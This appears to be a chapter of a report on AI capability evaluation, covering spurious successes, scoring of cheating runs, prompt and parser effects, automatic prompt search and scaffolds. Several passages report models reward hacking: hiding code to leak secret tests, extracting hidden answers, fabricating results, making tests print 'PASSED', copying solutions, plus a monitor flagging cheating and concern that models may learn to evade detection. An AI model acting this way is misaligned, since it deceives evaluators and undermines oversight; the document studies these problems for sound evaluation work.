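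A scorer can also accept work that is not good enough for its intended purpose. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults in real open-source software, and automatic tests check the repairs. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs by recent agents. All of these repairs are real successes at satisfying the tests, but about half are false successes when used as evidence that an agent can do a maintainer's work unaided. METR leaves open the possibility that further elicitation or human feedback would make the repairs acceptable.

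A developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous capability can get one by dismissing inconvenient successes as spurious. METR therefore allows evaluators to change and rerun a task because of a spurious success only if a clear bug made the task differ from its specification, or if people who repeat it find it significantly easier than the first human testers did. If the evaluators' choices about which runs to drop or repeat significantly lower the total score, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming.

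### Cheating

The 2024 guidelines mention scoring bugs but contain little about models that look for them. By June 2025 METR was reporting increasingly clear examples of AI systems trying to cheat on its tasks, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to improve the result without solving the task as intended. A model that searches for bugs that accept wrong answers can find them repeatedly, rather than hitting them at random, especially on tasks it can't solve without cheating.

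In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. Staff reviewed those 27 and confirmed 14. The other 13 were false alarms, so relying on the monitor alone would have penalized the model for cheating it hadn't done. The monitor can also miss cheating. When METR tested it on known cases from other models, it caught 95% of them. If that rate held, it missed about one case here, though it might miss new kinds of cheating more often. METR now also searches for keywords, and several people review the flagged runs.

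METR marked the 14 cheating runs as failures. Although they were only about 4% of the runs, this lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. When METR instead counted them as successes and also removed the seven broken tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged even this figure far from concerning for the risks under study, so how it counted the cheating runs hardly affected its conclusion.

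Marking cheating as failure can only lower a score, and the 2024 guidelines treated that kind of discretion with caution. Publishing the result under both rules, as METR did, shows readers how much it depends on the evaluators' judgement.

### Which score answers which question

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 100 tasks, and the automatic scorer passes 40 runs. The transcripts show that the model cheated in 5 of the 40. Of the 60 failures, 15 are spurious because the model refused in 8 and a bug cut off the instructions in 7. The other 45 are real failures or trade-offs that the evaluator has already tried to fix.

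The scorer's 40 is the least useful figure, since it includes the cheating and isn't corrected for the bugs. The 35 successes achieved without cheating show how often this model, in this exact set-up, does the work properly. That figure is also a lower bound on the model's capability, provided that none of the 35 came from memory or luck.

A developer with a safety threshold wants to know what the model could do with the refusals removed and the bug fixed. If the 15 spurious failures count as successes, the score is 50. METR's guidelines permit this cautious choice, but it assumes that the model would have solved all 15 tasks, including any that were beyond its ability. The evaluator can get a more accurate score by fixing these problems and running the 15 tasks again. If the model then solves 6, the score is 41.

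Leaving out the 15 runs gives 35 out of 85, which is also 41%. The two methods give the same result here only because the model did about as well on the repaired tasks as on the rest. If a model tends to refuse the hardest or most dangerous tasks, the results will differ, and the evaluator needs to rerun those tasks.

Similarly, the 5 runs with cheating don't show whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. The evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the tasks, which might add as many as 5 successes. The decision depends on the reruns if the threshold is 45, but not if it is 30 or 60.

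### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the choice of counting rule made a far larger difference. OpenAI had given METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, including its raw reasoning and a version that METR calls "railfree". During its usual measurement, METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged, in its own documentation, instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

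METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the cheating as success multiplied the estimate by more than 20 here, compared with an increase of less than 50% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and each has a different weakness.

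The figure of 11.3 hours counts tasks on which the model cheated as failures, which may be too harsh because the model might have been able to solve some of them honestly. The figure of 270 hours counts them as successes, which gives the model full credit for work it never did. Leaving the cheating runs out gives an estimate of 71 hours, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that carried most of the information. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person, so the 71-hour estimate is too imprecise to be of much use.

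The estimates were even less reliable because METR had very few tasks in November 2025 that would take a person more than 20 hours. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours with these tasks as unreliable. The horizon is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. If a model appears to succeed on most of the long tasks, that point lies beyond nearly all the data, and scoring a few runs differently can move it by hundreds of hours. Two of the three estimates lie in that region, as does much of the confidence interval around 11.3 hours.

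All three figures also depend on which cheating METR detected and how much the set-up encouraged it. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator might get a more usable result by stating which methods are off limits as well as closing the loopholes. This would be an unusual kind of elicitation, because it would aim to direct the model's effort towards doing the task rather than gaming the scorer.

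METR still had to judge the risk, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the evidence came partly from the company whose model was under review. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

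If less cheating is detected in a later model, its score is not necessarily more trustworthy. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because worse behaviour would probably have been noticed too. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

Longer tasks would help with the lack of data, and human judges would leave less for a model to exploit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, moves in that direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs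 themselves and considered none of them useful. A model can't pass such a test by finding a hidden answer file, but scoring each result takes expert time, and two experts may disagree on the score.

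## Prompts and answer formats

After fixing the bugs and broken tasks found in the transcripts, evaluators usually work on the prompt, because trying a new one takes only another run. They can change how it describes the task and what counts as success. They can include a few solved examples before the real problem, which is called *few-shot* prompting; a *zero-shot* prompt has no examples. They can also tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. An agent's prompt needs to describe its tools and token budget. The prompt also has to specify the format in which the scoring program will look for the answer.

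A prompt can supply a missing fact or prevent a misunderstanding, but it can't replace long training. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested this on citation checking with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. An automatic search found a better prompt, and the improvement held on citations not used in the search. But the model still performed worse than frontier models with the ordinary prompt.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) uses *headroom* to mean the most that better wording could add to a score while the weights, sampling settings and scoring rule stay fixed. In the notation above, headroom is $C(E) - s(e_0)$, where $e_0$ is the starting set-up and the set-ups in $E$ differ only in their prompts. As with the elicitation gap, an evaluator can only give a lower bound.

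### How a parser marks a correct answer wrong

Many tests rely on a parser, a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the correct answer is 160 and the model writes "The answer is 160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)," a parser that takes the last number will extract 40 and mark the answer wrong. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) gives this example and reports that such a parser misread about 15% of cases in a first trial. Khan's replacement looked for the label "Final Answer:", then for a boxed answer, and took the last number only if it found neither.

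A strict answer parser can greatly understate a model's ability. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. With one worked example in the prompt, the model scored 3.0% under a strict parser that accepted only a number after four hash marks. When the researchers instead prompted the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With sixteen examples, the strict score rose to 81.1% and the other fell to 84.5%. An evaluator using only the strict parser would have concluded that the extra examples had improved the model's arithmetic, when they had mostly taught it the answer format.

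Discarding badly formatted answers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques*, Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi (2025) used a scorer that searches for phrases such as "The answer is" and doesn't recognise "ANSWER: (A)". They excluded unrecognised answers when calculating accuracy. This avoids penalising a model for its formatting, but it also removes runs in which the model ran out of space before answering, which probably happens more often on harder questions.

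A second language model can judge whether an answer is equivalent to the official one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this method for one of its open-answer tests. The judge makes mistakes too, so evaluators should read samples of both the answers it accepted and those it rejected.

### Why examples and reasoning instructions mattered before 2025

Early language models tended to answer immediately, even when a problem needed several steps. In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the worked examples include the intermediate steps. Later that year Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and instead added "Let's think step by step."

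The order of working and answer matters because each token a model writes depends on those before it. A model that writes its working first can use the intermediate results when it reaches the answer, while one that answers first may stick to a guess. Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with a wrong answer, reached the right number in its working, and then returned to the wrong one. Adding the step-by-step phrase raised the model's score on GSM8K from 67.3% to 81.4%.

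An evaluator who left out an instruction to reason step by step could seriously underestimate a model. Developers have since trained models on many step-by-step solutions, so many models now reason this way without the instruction. The evidence for other popular additions to prompts was always weaker. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports no consistent trend in tests of encouraging, "positive thinking" phrases.

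### Whether elaborate prompts still help

In October 2025 Khan compared three prompts on three OpenAI models, using GSM8K. One prompt was the bare question. Another added a short request to think step by step. The most elaborate told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid common sense.

| Model | Problems | Bare question | Short instruction | Elaborate rules |
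|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion". The rules seem to have stopped gpt-4o from making unwarranted assumptions, but they made gpt-5 too literal. For example, under the rules gpt-5 took "two times older" than a one-year-old phone to mean three years old, when the expected answer was two.

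The evidence that the elaborate prompt helped gpt-4o is weak. The model's score was four problems in a hundred higher than with the short instruction, which could easily be chance, and only the elaborate prompt asked for the label that Khan's parser looked for first. One of the supposed errors under the short instruction was also arguably correct: gpt-4o continued the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which fits the differences, but the answer key gave 18. The result for gpt-5 on the full benchmark is firmer, with 48 errors under the short instruction and 79 under the elaborate prompt. But the elaborate prompt did no worse than the bare question, and gpt-5 scored 94% with the bare question, which left little room for any prompt to improve its score. It's also unclear which model Khan tested, since the paper gives a version label dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5's release.

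Work from 2026 by Pushkin and colleagues partly confirms the pattern. Mathstral, a small model built for mathematics, scored 83.8% on the bare question and 86.1% with the step-by-step phrase, but at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. Examples the model had written itself lowered its score much less. For Qwen and Llama, self-written examples generated with the step-by-step phrase gave the best results of all. A mismatch between the style of the dataset's examples and the model's own may therefore explain much of the drop. But all of these models are small and date from 2024, and the benchmark is the same one Khan used.

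*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) finds that more prescriptive prompts did worse on the hardest tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved a puzzle in all 100 attempts when the reasoning instructions were in a 10-line prompt, but in only 0–30% when they were in a product's 60-line prompt, where other lines made the model state its conclusion first. This is only one puzzle, but evaluators often build up long prompts the same way, by adding a line after each failure.

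Asking a model to think harder now achieves little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that a request for maximum effort made reasoning models write 10–15% more tokens under ordinary conditions, with similar or slightly better accuracy. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) finds that prompts to think deeply made coding agents produce 2.2 times as much reasoning text, with no median increase in useful steps such as gathering evidence or checking results. Misleading hints about a program's structure did more harm, making agents deliberate 4.2 times as much before their first edit.

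Carefully designed prompts can raise scores, but the effect depends on the task. Ikenoue and colleagues combined expert roles, emotional appeals and reasoning methods in prompts for Google's gemini-2.0-flash, and its average on 23 difficult tasks rose from 23.9% to 28.0%. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from a single task, counting objects, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. Accuracy on a task about geometric shapes fell from 33.6% to 17.6%. Giummarra and colleagues tested a carefully written manual prompt on the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It lowered both models' scores by about two points on HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from several documents, and raised them by two and four points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

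Evaluators should therefore still try elaborate prompts, but start with a short one and keep an addition only if it improves performance on the task in question. A low average can also obscure a single task on which a different prompt would have revealed a real ability.

### Automatic prompt search

Evaluators can automate this trial and error. A program proposes variants of a prompt, scores them on example tasks, keeps the best, and changes those to make the next variants. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, uses a language model to study failures and write the changes. It works as follows:

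1. Start with a short prompt. Divide the example tasks into a feedback set, for learning from mistakes, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on every task in the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt to improve. Keep those that have the best score on at least one selection task, drop any that another prompt equals or beats everywhere, and pick one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
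3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback tasks, and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does no better, discard it. Otherwise score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
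6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

GEPA's selection rule in step 2 keeps prompts that are mediocre overall but unusually good at something. A simpler rule, always improving the current best prompt, tends to get the search stuck. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the simpler rule raised the average score from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

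In one case, the starting prompt told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, such as to look for a related subject mentioned in the summary and to avoid paraphrasing the original question. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2% and that of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. A prompt search took about 3,900 runs on average, most of them to compare prompts.

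Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for a prompt that hurt performance without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey and the Nile to an ordinary instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction where the answer should have been, so an evaluator who read only the score would have badly misjudged the model.

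Independent tests support the gains but cast doubt on the need for such a complex method. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, compared GEPA with a plain search, in which a model proposes prompts after seeing random examples and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Both averaged 61.1% with GPT-4.1 Mini, up from 50.2%, and the plain search used 55% fewer runs. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and one mathematics benchmark, and the plain search did better on three others. Most of these results come from single runs, so the ranking on any one benchmark is uncertain.

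Giummarra and colleagues examined how GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Of the 250 test problems, 18 changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its token limit without giving a readable answer. In the other 6, its answer had been correct but in a format that the scorer rejected. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected demonstrably faulty mathematics. The improvement still counts as a gain for an elicitation study because the original test had understated the model's ability, but a higher token limit and a better parser might have achieved much of the gain without searching for a new prompt.

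The search can also lower a model's score. *MAGE* (2026) describes a test in which GEPA had only 30 training examples. Its prompts scored 34.0% on new questions, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. A fixed prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0%.

### The best of twenty equally good prompts

Part of the risk is luck, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good set-ups tried on 20 tasks. More questions reduce the effect but don't remove it. Suppose the set-ups are 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator scores each one on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the expected score of the best prompt is roughly

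$$p + z_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of questions and $z_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The square root is 0.05, or five percentage points, and for 20 draws $z_k$ is about 1.87. The best prompt will therefore score about 59%.

If every prompt fails on the same hard questions, the scores vary less and luck adds less to the best score. Prompts from an automatic search are usually related, so the calculation tends to exaggerate the effect of luck. Giummarra and colleagues simulated this effect for SkillOpt, a method that repeatedly edits a page of advice for the model. With 20 candidates, 50 questions and no real improvement, the best candidate typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. SkillOpt had reported a gain of 6.0 points for DeepSeek on MATH-500, but the gain on new questions was 0.4 points.

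Scores can fall on new questions for reasons other than luck. In one of Chen's searches, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the selection questions and 51.5% on the test. The reported figures imply about 20 candidate prompts and 30 selection questions. With those numbers, luck alone would raise the chosen prompt's selection score from a true 51.5% to a little under 70%, so the selection questions must also have been easier, or the prompt must have suited them in particular. Chen also found that longer searches raised selection scores on a mathematics benchmark but lowered test scores.

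The remedy, as before, is to score the chosen prompt again on fresh questions. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is still about ten percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400. The evaluator should also run the starting prompt on the same questions to see whether the search found a better one. Scoring five finalists on these questions and reporting the best score would reintroduce the bias.

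### When to stop working on prompts

Before working on the wording, an evaluator should fix the parser until almost no correct answer is marked wrong because of its format. The evaluator should then compare a bare question, a short instruction to reason first, and a fuller prompt with the necessary facts about tools and budget. If the task still seems sensitive to wording, it is worth running one automatic prompt search with a fixed budget. The evaluator can stop when another round produces no prompt that beats the current one on fresh development questions by more than the margin of error, and the remaining transcripts show real errors and few misunderstandings.

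At that point, changing something other than the prompt is likely to help more. *FAPO* (2026) describes a system that edits prompts first and changes the steps of the program around the model only if that isn't enough. On a benchmark that requires finding several documents to check a claim, the system added rounds of searching, and scores rose by 25 to 49 percentage points.

Evaluators should compare prompts again for each new model, because reusing the best prompt from an older model may lead them to underestimate the new one. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, but *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts helped most on the model used in the search and did not reliably transfer to others.

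## Tools and scaffolds

A good prompt tells a model how to approach a task, but the model needs a scaffold to run programs, open web pages and keep a record of earlier work. The evaluator chooses which of these actions to allow.

### The agent loop

Nearly every scaffold runs the loop introduced earlier, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. *ReAct*, a common basic scaffold, does little more than this.

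Suppose a task asks for the average price in a file of 5,000 sales records, and the model has a command line:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the command line and the token budget.
2. The model reasons that it doesn't know the file's layout, and writes a command to print the first five lines. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text.
3. The model sees a column of prices and writes a short program to average it. The program stops with an error, because some rows contain the word "unknown" instead of a number.
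4. The model reads the error message, changes the program to skip those rows, and gets an average of 41.70.
5. The model counts the skipped rows, finds only 12, and submits 41.70. The scaffold ends the loop and passes the answer to the scorer.

Without the loop, the model's work would have ended with the faulty program in step 3. But the scaffold could also have made the run fail. If it had cut the error message short, the model might not have had enough information to fix the program. If it treated any message without a command as a final answer, it might have stopped the run before the model had finished. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that an agent's score always reflects such choices as well as the model, including what input the model receives, how the scaffold parses its commands, and when the scaffold retries or stops.

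### What each addition repairs and what it can break

A command line lets a model hand calculations to a program and test its own work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra used one on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games without instructions. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

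Code also lets a model make mistakes faster. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task in which the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them.

A model with a command line may also be able to tamper with the scoring. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents change real software and hidden tests check the result. Originally, those tests ran in the same sandbox (an isolated computer environment) the agent had just used. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without repairing anything by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Some real agents forged or altered stored copies of other software the project relied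 on. The revised benchmark applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there.

Browsing gives a model facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training, but it may also give it the answers. With open network access, one frontier model copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so counting all 351 as failures would have been a larger error than counting them all as successes. Dan and colleagues now block every connection except the one to the model. When a task requires web research, evaluators can't do this and have to search the transcripts for visits to pages that contain the answers. ARC Prize turns off web search because an agent's queries could leak its private test tasks.

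Notes help when a run outgrows the model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. But notes can keep a model on a bad plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, encourages the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at step 4 that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to uncheck items on a list.

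*Context compaction* replaces older turns with a summary when the context window fills up. A cruder method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest turns, so the model loses its first observations and actions. Compaction keeps the gist but can lose details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the example of a summary that leaves out why a fix failed, so the agent might well try it again. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now has an experimental alternative to compaction in which Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier text.

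A reviewer can catch an error before the model builds on it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a scaffold in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder questions, this scaffold and another that planned before acting recovered from errors more often than ReAct did, with fewer tool calls. In AVO, NVIDIA's agent system for long tasks, the reviewer is a supervisor that watches for repeated, unproductive attempts and redirects the main agent. Any reviewer may reject correct work, or approve a mistake because it's a copy of the model that made it.

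Several agents can also work in parallel. In METR's Triframe scaffold, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose what to do, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. This protects against a single bad choice but takes many model calls per action. Claude Code's main agent can start subagents to search a large codebase. This keeps the search out of the main agent's context window, but the main agent may miss something that a subagent leaves out of its report. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, so the same scaffold may help one model and hold back another.

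### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model must work out the rules and goal by acting and watching what changes. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

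ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The table gives each score on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, and the cost of the run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
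| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what information they preserve for the model. With the Standard harness, the model must record the information it needs in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

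OpenAI had identified the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the unpublished games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

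OpenAI reports scores only for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none (the bottom row of the table), when there was presumably little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, may therefore have mattered more than OpenAI suggests. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences within a column, such as 98.4% against 99.9%, probably mean nothing.

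ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use when judging a model. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

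Some evidence supports its caution about custom scaffolds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had evidently supplied much of the skill behind the 97.1% score.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions few users will encounter. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as its products.

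The 99.9% figure is the better estimate of maximum capability. OpenAI says the two settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, so they are quite unlike a harness built for one game. Both tests used the same weights, and an evaluator who had only the Standard result would have underestimated Astra by at least 37 points. The adapter run also cost less at every level of effort, so the elicitation gap was cheap to close.

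The fairer figure for comparing Astra with other models is 62.7%, because ARC Prize scored the others with the Standard harness. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% in its launch announcement and mentioned the different harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison spread widely without that caveat, including in TNW's own coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

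In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that AVO had raised Claude Opus 5 from a "30% model baseline" to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but the two scores come from different sets of games and different reasoning settings. The baseline is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports 30.16% on the unpublished games at high reasoning effort. NVIDIA's 100% is for the 25 public games, which anyone can study while building a scaffold. Another system, VISTA, had already completed all 183 levels of those games with the same model. AVO's result is evidence of what the model can do on the public games with a good scaffold, but the 70-point difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, as NVIDIA acknowledges later in its post.

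### When a strong model writes the scaffold

Building a good scaffold takes skilled people days or weeks, so evaluators might prefer to have a model do it. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested this with strong "builder" models and a weaker "target" model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The questions came from four benchmarks about what people in a story or scene know, believe or want.

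Each builder received 195 questions with answers and a program that showed how to call the target. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on those questions, studied the errors and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions in the four benchmarks, which the builder had not seen in full.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt. All 57 scaffolds improved on that, averaging 76.3%. The best, written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, close to the 93.9% from a scaffold people had designed for this kind of question. Even GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own scaffold.

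The builders mostly relied on simple methods. All 57 scaffolds enforced an answer format, and 54 used routing, which identifies the benchmark a question came from and sends the question to a matching procedure. Only 7 added a step to check the answer, and only 3 took a vote among several answers. Scaffolds with a checking step averaged 67.9%, against 77.5% for the rest, but this may only mean that weaker builders were more likely to add one. Because every scaffold enforced an answer format, the study can't show how much that contributed.

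These gains are a poor guide to what GPT-5.4-mini can do, because many scaffolds answered questions without it. In the run that scored 91.2%, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without the target's help. In another run, which scored 87.9%, code answered practically all of them. Those scores mainly reflect the builder's skill at turning a benchmark's patterns into rules. An evaluator who wants to measure the target's maximum capability should exclude such scaffolds from $E$, for the same reason they would exclude a scaffold that contains the answers.

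Qian and colleagues also had five of the builders write scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, which averaged 76.1% without one. The scaffolds raised the average to 87.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, on which the model had started at 49%. The scaffold lowered the score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Evaluators should therefore also test strong models without a scaffold, in case they score higher.

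### Where the scaffold made little difference

In February 2026, METR did not find that developers' own coding agents outperform general scaffolds, a claim evaluators often hear. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 with Codex and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times to see how far chance could explain them, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

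METR didn't find this very surprising, because people mostly use the commercial agents interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a short report and offering to do more, although there was no user. METR also warns that it had adapted the two agents somewhat roughly, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have used it better.

However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. METR tested the same model and commercial agent on different tasks. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap, since Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks. When they compared scaffolds using models with published weights, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

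Published results on coding tasks suggest that the choice of scaffold mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But these figures come from separate reports, and the Claude range combines two models. The survey also finds that complicated scaffolds were no more reliably effective than simple ones.

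Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then ran five models in three scaffolds on the same GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 fitted the prediction, with only 4 to 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't, as its scores on the harder questions differed by 14 points, and by 28 after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. The three-role scaffold beat ReAct on those questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so an evaluator can't predict a scaffold's effect from how strong the model is.

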